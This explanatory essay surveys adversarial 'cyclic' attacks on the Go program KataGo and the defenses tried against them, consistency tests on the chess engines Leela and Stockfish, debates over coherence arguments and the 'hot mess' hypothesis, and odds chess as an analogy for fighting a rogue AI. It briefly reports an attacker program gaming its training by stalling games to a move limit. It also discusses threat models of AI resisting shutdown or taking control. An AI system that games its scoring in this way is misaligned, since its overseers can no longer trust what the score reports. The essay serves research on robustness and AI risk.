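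In one game that the team's Go expert analyzed, the adversary set up the small group at move 20 and began the encirclement at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved its ring with moves that a player with only a few months' experience might find. In games like this, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances typically stays above 99% until late in the game, and often drops sharply just one move before the capture.

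At 4,096 visits, ordinary KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to the adversary, and KataGo with the passing rule lost 95.7% of 1,052. Training the adversary took 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and an earlier version trained with 7.6% was already winning 94% of its games.

KataGo loses less often when it searches more. The adversary's win rate fell to 82% with KataGo at one million visits per move and to 72% at ten million, though each figure comes from only 50 games. Wang and colleagues also collected ten positions in which KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them.

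However, search is a slow and incomplete defense. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. After training against opponents that search more, the adversary set traps that closed about eight moves after KataGo's last chance to escape, instead of six, so KataGo had to search further ahead to detect them. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion.

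The attack also works on other programs. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, which even the best human players almost never beat. People can use the method much more effectively. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot on a popular Go server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine free stones, a head start that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other people have since used cyclic attacks against several more programs, including FineArt, whose code is not public.

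This partly answers the complaint that the adversary had an unfair advantage because it could consult KataGo's network and play a million practice games. Players can use the weakness without these advantages, although finding it may well have required them, since Go players had used KataGo for years and, as far as Wang and colleagues know, had never exploited it.

The cyclic attack also supports the claim that optimizers find strategies people don't foresee, although the program that found it was bad at Go and people understood the strategy well enough to copy it.

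### Why no rating scale fits

The cyclic adversary really does play badly. Tony Wang, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. A public version played more than 2,300 games on the Go server and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, which is novice level. (It chose its moves as if its human opponents would reply like KataGo, which may have cost it a few games.)

So KataGo beats amateurs, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary. Strength here is non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors. Call the three ratings K for KataGo, A for the adversary and H for a human amateur. Under the Elo formula, a player who scores more than 50% must have the higher rating, so the results require

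K > H, A > K and H > A.

The first two imply that A is greater than H, which contradicts the third. A 97.3% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 620 points, so the adversary's rating would have to be about 620 points above that of a superhuman program, yet novices beat the adversary. Playing more games would not resolve the contradiction. If each player in such a circle beat the next equally often, the best-fitting ratings would all be equal and would predict an even score in every pairing.

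According to the website of KataGo's training run, its published ratings might be slightly inflated because the networks play only one another, and the run uses a variety of networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects. Even Wang and colleagues, in estimating that KataGo is superhuman, assume that rating differences add up across several programs. That assumption is probably reasonable for normal games, because cyclic positions rarely affect them.

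Exploitability instead measures how much more the best possible opponent for a fixed strategy could gain against it than under perfect play by both sides. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the players alternate colors, two perfect players would average 0. An adversary that wins 97.3% of its games averages 0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946, so KataGo's exploitability at that setting is at least 0.946, out of a maximum of 1. Researchers can calculate exploitability exactly for some small games, including simple forms of poker, but for Go they can only train adversaries and see how well the adversaries do.

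Timbers and colleagues developed a similar method at around the same time and used it against a copy of AlphaZero. Wang and colleagues report that this adversary won 90% of games when AlphaZero did not search and 65% when it searched with 800 visits. The copy had never played a human, and Wang and colleagues' estimates of its strength at 800 visits range from the top 300 human players to slightly superhuman. Their own attack was the first of the two to succeed against clearly superhuman play.

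KataGo was exploitable despite two reasons to expect otherwise. Idealized versions of self-play converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, and earlier researchers had argued that real games become more transitive as the players get stronger.

### Three defenses

One objection to the experiment is that the frozen KataGo could not learn from its losses, whereas a person would have become suspicious after a game or two. In December 2022 Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. Five months later, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the newest network, which needed only 32 visits per move to beat it. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of its games against that network at 4,096 visits.

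Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense and two others against newly trained attackers:

- **Attack positions.** They took KataGo networks from December 2023 and May 2024, which had received more than twice as much of Wu's special training.
- **Nine rounds of attack and defense.** In each round they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, which supplied 18% of its games, and then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo.
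- **A transformer network.** KataGo then used a convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighboring patches. A transformer can relate distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues trained a new transformer-based program, which won two of three games against professionals. They put it at about top human level with 32,768 visits.

New attackers beat all three:

| Defense | Victim's visits per move | Attack | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute as share of victim's |
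|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, December 2023 | 512 | "Gift" | 91% | 6% |
| Attack positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | Cyclic | 65% | 13% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | Cyclic | 75% | 9% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | Cyclic | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | 512 | Cyclic, new variant | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds | 4,096 | Cyclic, ninth adversary | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | 65,536 | Cyclic, ninth adversary | 42% | 26% |
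| Transformer | 65,536 | Cyclic | 78% | 467% |

The last column includes any training an attacker had received before it was trained against the listed victim. The transformer's figure is 467% because the transformer had received little training and its attacker started from the original cyclic adversary. The extra training needed to beat the transformer took less computing power than training the transformer itself.

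KataGo can easily be trained to resist a known attack, but finding a new one is also easy. In February 2024, Wu added positions from the two December 2023 attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the gift attacker's win rate had fallen from 91% to 0% at 512 visits, and the cyclic attacker's from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. The additional training for the attacker that beat the May network took less than 1% of the computing power used to train that network.

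The nine-round defense gave partial protection. Its final network beat all the earlier adversaries, and the adversary variant that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. The network also became weaker at ordinary play, losing 66% of games to the KataGo network it started from. Training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders, which limited how many attacks the defenders could practice against.

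In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones in a spot where it then needs to capture one back. The recapture would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid, so a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed dead survives. KataGo trained with this rule, and its network receives an input marking the moves the rule forbids.

Training the gift attacker also produced a small example of a proxy problem. To save time, the training program stopped games at 900 moves and scored the board as it stood. The attacker learned to drag games out until they reached this limit. Tseng and colleagues worried that it would learn to stall in positions it would lose if play continued, so they began to count stalled games as losses. The share of games reaching the limit dropped from 59% to 22%. It fell to zero only after they penalized stalling more than the heaviest possible defeat.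 Until then, the attacker had probably still done better by stalling than by losing by a wide margin.

### What causes the blind spot

Wu gave an explanation in a comment under the essay *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. To tell whether a group is safe, a network has to judge how many empty points touch it. A convolutional network could do this with a simple rule that passes counts from stone to stone along the group. He estimated that such a rule would work in more than 99.9% of cases, so training would do little to replace it with a more complicated, correct one. A count passed around a ring of stones could return to where it started, so the network might count the same empty points twice. He was more than 70% confident that this combination of convolutional networks and scarce data was the main cause.

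Some evidence comes from inside the network. Wang and colleagues compared its activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, so that the ring was complete in only one of them. The activity was similar up to layer 25 and then differed sharply in a few parts of layer 26. Wu's special training changed the network's activity in much the same parts.

The transformer's losses are evidence against the part of this explanation that attributes the weakness to convolution. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead, because a program that only plays an opponent with the same strengths and misjudgments will rarely have those misjudgments exploited. But they reached this hypothesis by elimination and did not test it directly, and they acknowledge that the fault could lie with deep learning more generally.

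The defended networks seem to lack a concept that people grasp immediately. The successful cyclic attacks differ mainly in the size and position of the ring and the shape of the small group inside it. These differences barely matter to a human player, who can use the same defense each time. The networks learned to handle the variants they had trained against but still failed on new ones.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

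The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. KataGo now has much larger networks, and its main training run began switching to transformers in August 2026. Apparently nobody has published an attempt to train new adversaries against any of these networks, so nobody can say with confidence how robust they are. Attacking them is probably harder than it was in 2022, because the training data now include many cyclic positions. But earlier patches did not stop new variants of the attack, and the attack on Tseng and colleagues' transformer suggests that switching to transformers will not be enough by itself. An April 2025 note on KataGo's *Extra Networks* page still described neural networks in Go as weak in positions with very large groups or capturing races.

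A three-game match in July 2026 gives newer evidence about KataGo's ordinary strength. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won it 2–1. According to *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), in Hong Kong's 信報, Shin started the deciding game with two free stones, worth a lead of about 18 points. KataGo had to move within 20 seconds, while Shin had five hours. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), in Guangzhou's 羊城晚报, describes how Shin won the second game by using up space early with a long standard sequence and then protecting his lead. Neither report mentions anything like a cyclic attack.

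The best player in the world needed two extra stones to beat KataGo with conventional play, whereas Pelrine used the cyclic attack to beat an earlier version even after giving it nine extra stones.

### Is KataGo efficient?

The 2022 version of KataGo fails both parts of Arbital's test for efficiency because people can systematically predict a serious error. Anyone can write down the rule before the game: if an opponent gets KataGo to form a ring around a small group and then surrounds the ring, KataGo will usually not save the ring in time. A person who knows this rule can predict that KataGo's 99% estimate of its chance of winning is far too high, and can name a better move, such as capturing the small group inside the ring.

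This is a much clearer failure than AlphaGo's loss to Lee Sedol in game 4, and a counterexample to the assumption that superhuman play implies efficiency. Yudkowsky's 2016 description of AlphaGo as "superhuman with bugs" fits KataGo well.

A defender of the efficiency claim could reply that efficiency is defined relative to a particular person. Perhaps nobody could predict KataGo's mistakes before 2022, so it may have been efficient relative to everyone. That reading is consistent, but it makes efficiency a fragile property to rely on. Once Pelrine had studied some game records, KataGo was no longer efficient relative to him, although the program had not changed. Years of heavy use by strong players had not shown that KataGo made no predictable errors.

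The comparison with the stock market suggests another defense. When traders discover a predictable error in a share price, their trading tends to remove it. A frozen program cannot correct itself this way, so it may fall under Arbital's exception for systems that can't modify themselves. Wu's retraining was a slow version of this correction, and it removed particular attacks but left similar ones available. A program that kept learning while under attack might do better, and Tseng and colleagues suggest trying this in future work. But organizations often deploy AI systems with fixed networks, so a frozen victim is realistic.

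Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be especially vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues, however, argue that Go programs should have been among the easier systems to make robust. The programs are far better than people in normal play, attackers are limited to legal moves, and because the game is purely competitive, there is no basic conflict between playing well and resisting attack. The designers also had a clear target, since a novice can learn to stop the cyclic attack in a few minutes. Because robustness has been so hard to achieve in Go, Tseng and colleagues expect it to be harder in open-ended tasks.

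Their argument is persuasive for systems trained in a similar way, but every program in these experiments learned through AlphaZero-style self-play. Other methods train against a varied population of opponents or aim directly at an equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can beat on average. Both teams call these methods promising, but neither tested them in Go.

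## Leela and Stockfish: are superhuman chess engines consistent?

Researchers can test a chess engine for consistency without finding an opponent that beats it. The rules of chess guarantee that some pairs of positions have the same value, so an engine that gives them different values must be wrong about at least one, even if nobody can say which. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applies this test to Leela Chess Zero, which is modeled on AlphaZero, and to Stockfish.

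### Four rules

Like AlphaZero, Leela gives each position a value between −1 and +1. Fluri and colleagues allowed it 400 search visits per evaluation, enough for superhuman play, and tested whether its evaluations followed four rules.

Playing the only legal move can't change the value of a position, and neither can exchanging the roles of White and Black. Rotating or reflecting the board also makes no difference in positions without pawns or castling rights, because only pawns and castling give a chessboard a direction. The fourth rule, which is a little looser, is that an engine's value should hardly change after the engine plays the move it recommends, because the value is supposed to reflect best play by both sides. Small drifts are normal as the end of the game gets closer, and Fluri and colleagues did not count them as failures.

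For three of the rules, they used 400,000 middlegame positions from master-level games. Pawnless positions are rare in such games, so they tested rotations and reflections on 200,000 randomly generated ones with eight pieces each. They compared each position with seven transformed versions and kept the largest gap, which gave this rule more chances to fail.

| Rule | Gap over 0.1 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 1 |
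|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | <0.01% |
| Recommended move | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | <0.01% |
| Forced move | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | <0.01% |
| Colors exchanged | 0.07% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% |

A gap of 0.5 is a difference of 25 percentage points in the expected score. Leela had gaps at least that large in about 180 of the random positions, and in about 120 of the master positions after its own recommended move. In the worst examples Fluri and colleagues show, rotating or reflecting the board changed Leela's estimated chance of winning by up to 69 percentage points. The failures in master positions are more informative because the random positions look little like the games Leela trained on.

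More search reduces these failures. With a single visit, the recommended-move gap exceeded 0.5 in 3.2% of positions, about a hundred times the rate at 400 visits. Progress was slower beyond 400 visits, with an eightfold increase to 3,200 reducing the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the size of the gap. If that trend continued, a tenfold reduction would take roughly 13 to 80 times as much search.

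Random sampling also misses many of the worst cases. Fluri and colleagues wrote a genetic algorithm that starts with 1,000 random boards, favors those where Leela's value changes most when the board is rotated 180 degrees, and recombines and alters them for up to 20 generations. At 1,600 visits, random sampling found gaps above 0.75 in 0.01% of boards, while the first run of the genetic search found them in 0.09%. The genetic search was no better at finding small gaps. As with the attacks on Go programs, a low failure rate on ordinary positions is weak evidence about what a deliberate search will find.

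Stockfish can evaluate positions with a neural network or with its older handwritten formula. Fluri and colleagues adjusted the search so that each version scored about evenly against Leela. This took 81,000 positions per evaluation with the network and 4.1 million with the formula. After the recommended move, gaps above 0.5 appeared in 1.1% of positions for the network version and 0.2% for the formula version. These rates aren't comparable with Leela's, because Stockfish outputs a 100% chance of winning once its evaluation is high enough, which inflates the gaps. But the two versions of Stockfish can be compared with each other, and they differed considerably in consistency at about the same playing strength. When Fluri and colleagues cut the formula version's search to 81,000 positions, its advantage in consistency disappeared, so the extra search had probably caused it.

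### Buying at 68 cents and selling for nothing

One of the failures comes from a master-level game. Leela put Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, it put the chance at 0%. The move is a blunder that lets White go for checkmate.

Suppose Leela traded on its own estimates and was offered a ticket that pays $1 if Black wins. Before the move, Leela would pay 68 cents for the ticket. After playing its own recommended move, it would value the ticket at nothing and give it back for free. Leela would lose 68 cents even though nothing random had happened and the opponent hadn't moved. A trader with a copy of Leela could look up both prices in advance and run this one-step money pump without risk.

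One large revision does not prove that Leela's estimates are bad. The second evaluation starts one move further on, so its search reaches positions that the first one missed, and a reasoner with limited time should be free to revise an estimate after more thought. If Leela's estimates are good, about a third of the positions that it rates at 68% should turn out not to be wins.

The defense doesn't work for rotations. A ticket on a pawnless position pays the same as a ticket on that position turned upside down, and Leela gets the same amount of search for both. If Leela prices them differently, a trader can sell it the expensive ticket and immediately buy back the cheap one.

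Still, the trader needs a computer, and Arbital claims that people will be unable to specify a large violation in advance. Someone without a copy of Leela can predict that about three master positions in 10,000 will produce a large gap after the recommended move, but can't say which ones, so these blunders aren't predictable in the way KataGo's mistake is.

### Fortresses

People can predict another kind of error without a computer. A fortress is a defensive setup that the stronger side cannot break into despite its extra pieces. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives a simple example. White has extra pieces and can move the rooks around, but Black doesn't have to capture them and can shuffle the king back and forth forever. Even a beginner can see that this is a draw. Stockfish evaluates it as clearly winning for White until its search gets close enough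 to the 50-move rule, which allows a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. According to the post, Leela does no better on these positions.

Fortresses also occur in real games. The Spectator Australia's *Man and machine* (2025) describes an April 2025 game between Stockfish and Leela, from a match that Stockfish won. Stockfish, playing White, evaluated its position as essentially a certain win. Leela then gave up its queen to build a fortress with no entry points for White's queen and rooks. Stockfish maneuvered for more than thirty moves and sacrificed material to try to force a way in, but the fortress held and the game was drawn after 132 moves. According to the column, humans readily see the fortress that Stockfish missed. Leela recognized it too, so the two engines don't share all their blind spots.

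A comment under the post explains why this weakness has lasted. Stockfish's developers accept a change only if it passes a series of test games between versions of the program. Fortresses are rare, so code for detecting them has historically added too little strength to justify the extra complexity. The commenter thinks it would be fairly easy to make a version that handled fortresses correctly but was slightly weaker overall. The post's author suspects a deeper problem in how engines evaluate a position, which they do piece by piece while people take it in as a whole.

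### Are chess engines efficient?

In 2016 Yudkowsky placed machine chess "well into the pure superhuman regime". He wrote that if even the smartest human claimed to see a flaw in a program's play with the naked eye, the right response was "ha ha". Arbital describes chess programs as efficient only relative to an ordinary person, which is a weaker claim.

Fortresses are a problem for both statements. A person can predict that Stockfish will overrate the chances of the side with extra pieces if that side has no way to break through. Epistemic efficiency rules out this kind of predictable bias in one direction, and a beginner can sometimes see it.

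Overrating fortresses does much less damage to Stockfish's instrumental efficiency, which concerns its choice of moves. Once a position is a dead draw, overrating it does no harm as long as the engine keeps the draw. The bias matters only if Stockfish chooses a line that allows a fortress over a winning one, and even then it draws rather than loses. The opponent must also survive long enough to build the fortress, which few people could do against Stockfish. KataGo's blind spot, by contrast, makes it lose games to amateurs that it would otherwise be certain to win. Yudkowsky's statement is therefore a good guide to who will win a chess game, but too strong as a claim about every judgment the program makes.

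The post about fortresses uses them to argue that an AI can be dangerous without being efficient. Stockfish beats every human player despite misjudging positions that beginners understand, and the author thinks an AI could likewise take control of the world while still failing at some puzzles that people find easy. This supports the critic on Arbital who doubted that arguments about AI risk need a property as strong as efficiency. It also means that a system's silly mistakes don't show that people would beat it.

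### Why expect coherence at all?

The theoretical case for coherence starts from losses like the one with the ticket. A strategy is dominated if another is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The argument is that incoherent agents can end up following dominated strategies, but sufficiently capable agents won't, so they will behave as if they maximize expected utility. Many writers then conclude that these agents will pursue goals in the outside world, acquire resources and resist being shut down.

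Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, objected that any behavior maximizes some utility function. For any program, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to the action the program would take after each possible history and 0 to every other action. The program then maximizes expected utility perfectly, even if all it does is make a robot twitch. Under such a function, Leela's rook move to e8 was not a blunder, because the function values playing exactly that move in that position. If every program counts as a maximizer, we learn nothing about what a superintelligence will do from knowing that it will be one.

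*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls this argument technically sound but thinks it overlooks a connection between coherence and goals. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, by Katja Grace, also accepts that some utility function will always fit, but argues that coherence arguments still describe a pressure toward pursuing goals. Other defenders say this pressure comes from training. If developers score a system on outcomes, behavior that goes in circles and wastes resources will score badly and training will remove it, even if some strange preference about histories would have made it rational.

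This argument is reasonable, but it adds the premise that the system comes to care about outcomes. Shah doesn't dispute that people will probably build systems with goals, only that the mathematics alone shows this. In one illustration, students trade on a pretend stock market. None of them cares about ending up with play money, but they all want the share prices to show their favorite numbers, so the market would be full of easy profits that nobody bothers to take. A defender replied that such students would soon run out of money, leaving consistent traders to set the prices. This reply assumes that at least some of the students are trying to make money.

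In chess, the designers supplied the missing premise by training Leela to win, so the consistency tests are still meaningful despite Shah's objection. But the objection does limit what we can infer from a good result, because even a perfectly consistent chess engine would show only that training on an outcome can produce consistency about that outcome.

*Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) largely agrees with Shah, though its author later lost confidence in the two definitions it relies on. It adds that coherence is a property of preferences at one moment. An agent that trades apples for bananas today and bananas for apples tomorrow may simply have changed its preferences. Frozen engines avoid this complication too, because the same network evaluates both the board and the rotated board.

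*There are no coherence theorems*, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, disputes an earlier step. The most cited result, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, shows that an agent's preferences fit expected utility maximization if and only if they satisfy four axioms. It doesn't mention dominated strategies or show that violating the axioms leaves an agent worse off. Some of the other cited theorems do mention such losses, but they concern only beliefs or assume some of the axioms.

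Thornley focuses on completeness, the axiom that for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. In his example of a third possibility, someone chooses between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, they would take the egg once a dollar was added to it, but many people would still have no preference. These people have a "preferential gap" between the egg and the album. No utility function can represent their preferences, because two options with equal utility stop being equal when one of them improves.

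One money pump is meant to exploit this. Let A be the egg with a dollar, A− the egg alone, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A− and has a gap between B and each of the others. Starting with A, the agent may swap it for B, since it doesn't prefer A to B. It may then swap B for A−. It now has the egg without the dollar, which is worse than what it started with.

But the agent doesn't have to make the second swap. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing an option that is strictly worse than one the agent turned down earlier. An agent with this policy remembers that it gave up A, refuses A−, and keeps the album. Thornley proves that, if the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades on offer, the policy protects it from every money pump of this kind and never requires it to act against its preferences. An agent can therefore avoid dominated strategies without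 being an expected utility maximizer.

One critic replied that by Thornley's standard there are no impossibility theorems about voting either, since Arrow's theorem also rests on assumptions that someone could reject. Thornley answered that he was using other writers' definition, under which a coherence theorem must show that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility, and that no theorem shows this. On that definition he is right. The critic has a point about the title, but arguing about terminology can't settle the important question of whether real systems will have preferential gaps.

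Chess engines can't settle the question of completeness either, because Leela and Stockfish give every position a single number, which makes any two positions comparable by design. The engines fail instead by assigning different numbers to equivalent positions.

The engines show that competitive pressure removes inconsistency where it loses games. Search makes Leela stronger and more consistent, and it passes the tests in most positions. When a mistake almost never affects a result, as with fortresses, the developers' test games give them little reason to fix it, so it can last for years even though beginners can see it. Real selection pressure probably produces agents whose remaining inconsistencies are rare or do little harm in the situations that shaped them, but may do more harm in new situations, as KataGo's opponents discovered.

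### The hot mess hypothesis

In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He pointed out that humans are apparently the smartest creatures on Earth and are also inconsistent, changeable and self-defeating.

To test this, he recruited 14 acquaintances with backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them listed 60 entities: machine learning models, animals and other organisms, well-known people, and institutions. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence. Another six ranked them by coherence, which the instructions described partly as how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behavior. Nobody saw the hypothesis or ranked both qualities. Within each category (living creatures, organizations and machine learning models), the entities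 one group ranked as more intelligent were the ones the other group ranked as less coherent.

The survey measures opinions, and the raters disagreed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein himself called it a pilot study and noted that a crow may seem less coherent than a sea anemone only because people understand fewer of its reasons. He also noted that an agent can become more effective even as it becomes less coherent, if its abilities grow faster than its coherence falls. This matters for AI risk because a badly aimed system's effectiveness would make it dangerous.

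Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, moved from opinions to measurements. They gave language models the same question many times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Hägele and colleagues define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. They associate bias with the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal, and variance with accidents. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared bias of 4 and no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half is right on average, so it has no bias. Its variance is 4, and its error-incoherence is 1.

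They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and safety questions. These models all date from 2025 or earlier and are much weaker than current ones. The clearest result was that error-incoherence increased as models reasoned longer or took more actions. This held even when they compared a model's longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Results for model size were mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions. On the hardest questions, it stayed level or rose with size, though that trend was noisy.

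Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical function. Larger models ended up closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell much faster than their variance. They took this to mean that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. On the science questions, averaging several answers worked against the trend, because variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged while bias stayed the same.

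*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that this is not the coherence people worry about. A model with tiny variance and even smaller bias would be almost perfect at its task but score as extremely incoherent, because nearly all of its remaining error would be variance. A rock would score as perfectly coherent because it always does the same thing. The critique also argues that the small models imitating an optimizer were biased because they lacked ability, and that their bias is not evidence about capable systems with the wrong goal.

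One of the paper's authors replied that the term "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise, and that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for alignment. The revised version says "error-incoherence", and the summary by Hägele and colleagues now reports an inconsistent relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence. The summary still treats the results as evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of an unintended goal. That inference is weak because the measure describes how consistent the remaining errors are across samples, not how many there are or how effectively the system acts the rest of the time.

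Leela makes the difference between the two ideas of coherence easy to see. Fluri and colleagues ran it in a mode with almost no randomness, so it gives virtually the same value each time it evaluates the same position. All of its error is then bias, and its error-incoherence is about zero, even in the position where its estimate drops from 68% to 0% after its own move. By the standard of the ticket trader, that is the clearest incoherence in the data. (If one treated rotated boards as random variations of the same question, the gaps between them would count as variance.)

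On the trader's standard, the trend runs against the hot mess hypothesis, because Leela's values conflict less often the more it searches. This fits one of Hägele and colleagues' findings, since Leela's search averages over many positions, much as they averaged over many answers. But Fluri and colleagues gave Leela more search on the same positions. They did not check whether large gaps are more common in harder positions, which would be a closer parallel to Hägele and colleagues' main finding about long reasoning.

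Fluri and colleagues also tested two language models on forecasting questions, where the rules of probability take the place of the rules of chess. The probabilities that an event will happen and that it won't should add up to 100%. GPT-3.5-turbo's answers were off by more than 20 percentage points on 52.6% of questions, and the stronger GPT-4's were on 10.9%. On a harder check involving conditional probabilities, GPT-4 failed 58.8% of the time, not much better than the weaker model's 68.6%. When the researchers told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, failures on the first check fell to 2.9%, but failures on a check that only reworded the question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. The samples were small, so the rise may be noise, but the results showed no sign that making a model consistent in one respect made it more consistent in general.

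## Chess with missing pieces: how far skill makes up for fewer resources

In most of the games described so far, both sides started with equal resources. In a conflict with a superhuman AI, people might start with nearly all of the money, weapons and power plants. Some writers doubt that this would help much. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity to an amateur playing a chess grandmaster. He argued that there was little point in working out how the conflict would unfold, since the weaker side should expect to lose. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), took this to mean that no advantage in resources would be enough. To test this, titotal played Stockfish at piece odds, a traditional handicap in which the stronger player starts without some pieces.

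### An extra queen

titotal's rating was about 1,100 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, and Stockfish 14's was an estimated 3,549. By the Elo formula, titotal should score about one point in every 1.3 million games on level terms. Stockfish played at its highest setting on Lichess, with one second per move.

| Missing from Stockfish's side | titotal's results | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
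| Queen | Lost 1 game in 10 | About 90% |
| Two bishops | Alternating losses and wins | About 50% |
| Rook | First win after about 50 games | About 2% |
| Knight | Lost every game (only a few played) | 0% |

With an extra queen, titotal played safe moves and exchanged pieces whenever possible. On the usual scale (queen 9, rook 5, bishop and knight 3, pawn 1), a full set apart from the king is worth 39 points. Stockfish started without its queen and so had 30, which gave titotal 30% more. Exchanging all the bishops and knights left titotal with 27 points against 18, a lead of 50%, and left Stockfish fewer pieces to set traps with. titotal still won easily when Stockfish had more time to calculate.

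An extra rook helped much less, although it is nominally worth only one point less than two bishops. Rooks usually stay in their corners through the opening, so Stockfish was in effect playing with a full set at first. It had usually won back most of the material before titotal could use the extra rook.

titotal concluded that some shortages of resources are too large for any amount of skill to overcome. Miles's reasoning would have made it "obvious" that Stockfish could win without its queen, and it couldn't. If people discovered a rogue AI early, while it still depended on them for electricity and servers, their advantage might be large enough. titotal also suggested that a less intelligent AI under human control might defeat a more intelligent one that had fewer resources.

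### An engine that expects perfect replies

Some readers objected that Stockfish was the wrong engine for the test. An ordinary engine looks for the move that does best against the opponent's best reply. This works very well in a level game, where it approximates an equilibrium strategy. But when the engine is a queen down, every move loses against best replies, and its search does little to favor moves that would confuse a person.

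Suppose an engine can set a trap for an amateur, who finds the only good reply 40% of the time and otherwise loses. The engine can instead allow an exchange of rooks, after which the amateur wins 95% of the time. The trap gives the engine a 60% chance of winning, and the exchange gives it 5%. But an engine that assumes perfect replies will choose the exchange if the good reply to the trap would leave it slightly worse off than the exchange would.

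Stockfish's play in these games probably also fails Arbital's test for instrumental efficiency, at least if its goal is to beat its human opponent. Club players know that the side with less material should avoid exchanges, so they could have named a better strategy before the game.

### Training against imitations of people

The volunteers who develop Leela have since built versions of it for odds games. They began with ordinary networks and a setting called Contempt, which makes Leela expect weaker replies. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), the quality of play fell quickly as more pieces were missing. With a bishop gone, the network seemed to "hallucinate" it back onto the board, and neglected the pawn weaknesses caused by the missing bishop. Unfamiliar positions were therefore a second problem, besides the assumption of perfect replies.

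In 2024 the developers began training networks specifically for odds games. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) explains that in the training games Leela started without a knight and played an engine that imitated strong human players. The two sides never switch roles, so the network learns odds play for one color and human play for the other. Its search can then look for moves that people are likely to answer badly. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who tunes the programs and runs most of them on his home computers, reports in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that the networks were trained on 100,000 to 500,000 games each. This is far fewer than AlphaZero's 44 million because each network started from a strong existing one.

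The first such network played 18 games at knight odds against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes per side plus 10 seconds per move. It won 14, drew 2 and lost 2. Komodo Dragon, a conventional engine, had played 21 games against grandmasters under the same conditions, winning 3, drawing 8 and losing 10. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM David Navara* (2024) lists those Komodo matches and an earlier one, and the grandmasters won all four.

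In February 2025 the developers also changed the search. An ordinary AlphaZero-type search chooses moves for both sides in the same way, so the longer it runs, the more reliably it finds the opponent's best reply. The program then abandons its traps because it has found the way out of them. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) introduced a method that models the opponent as searching only shallowly. Wherever the opponent is to move, the search runs normally for a small number of visits, then divides later visits among the replies in the same proportions. If the first ten visits were split 6, 3 and 1 among three replies, later visits go to those replies with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, even if deeper search shows that the first is a blunder. Leela's own moves still get the full search.

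Joshi compared the two methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Win rate, ordinary search | Win rate, search contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

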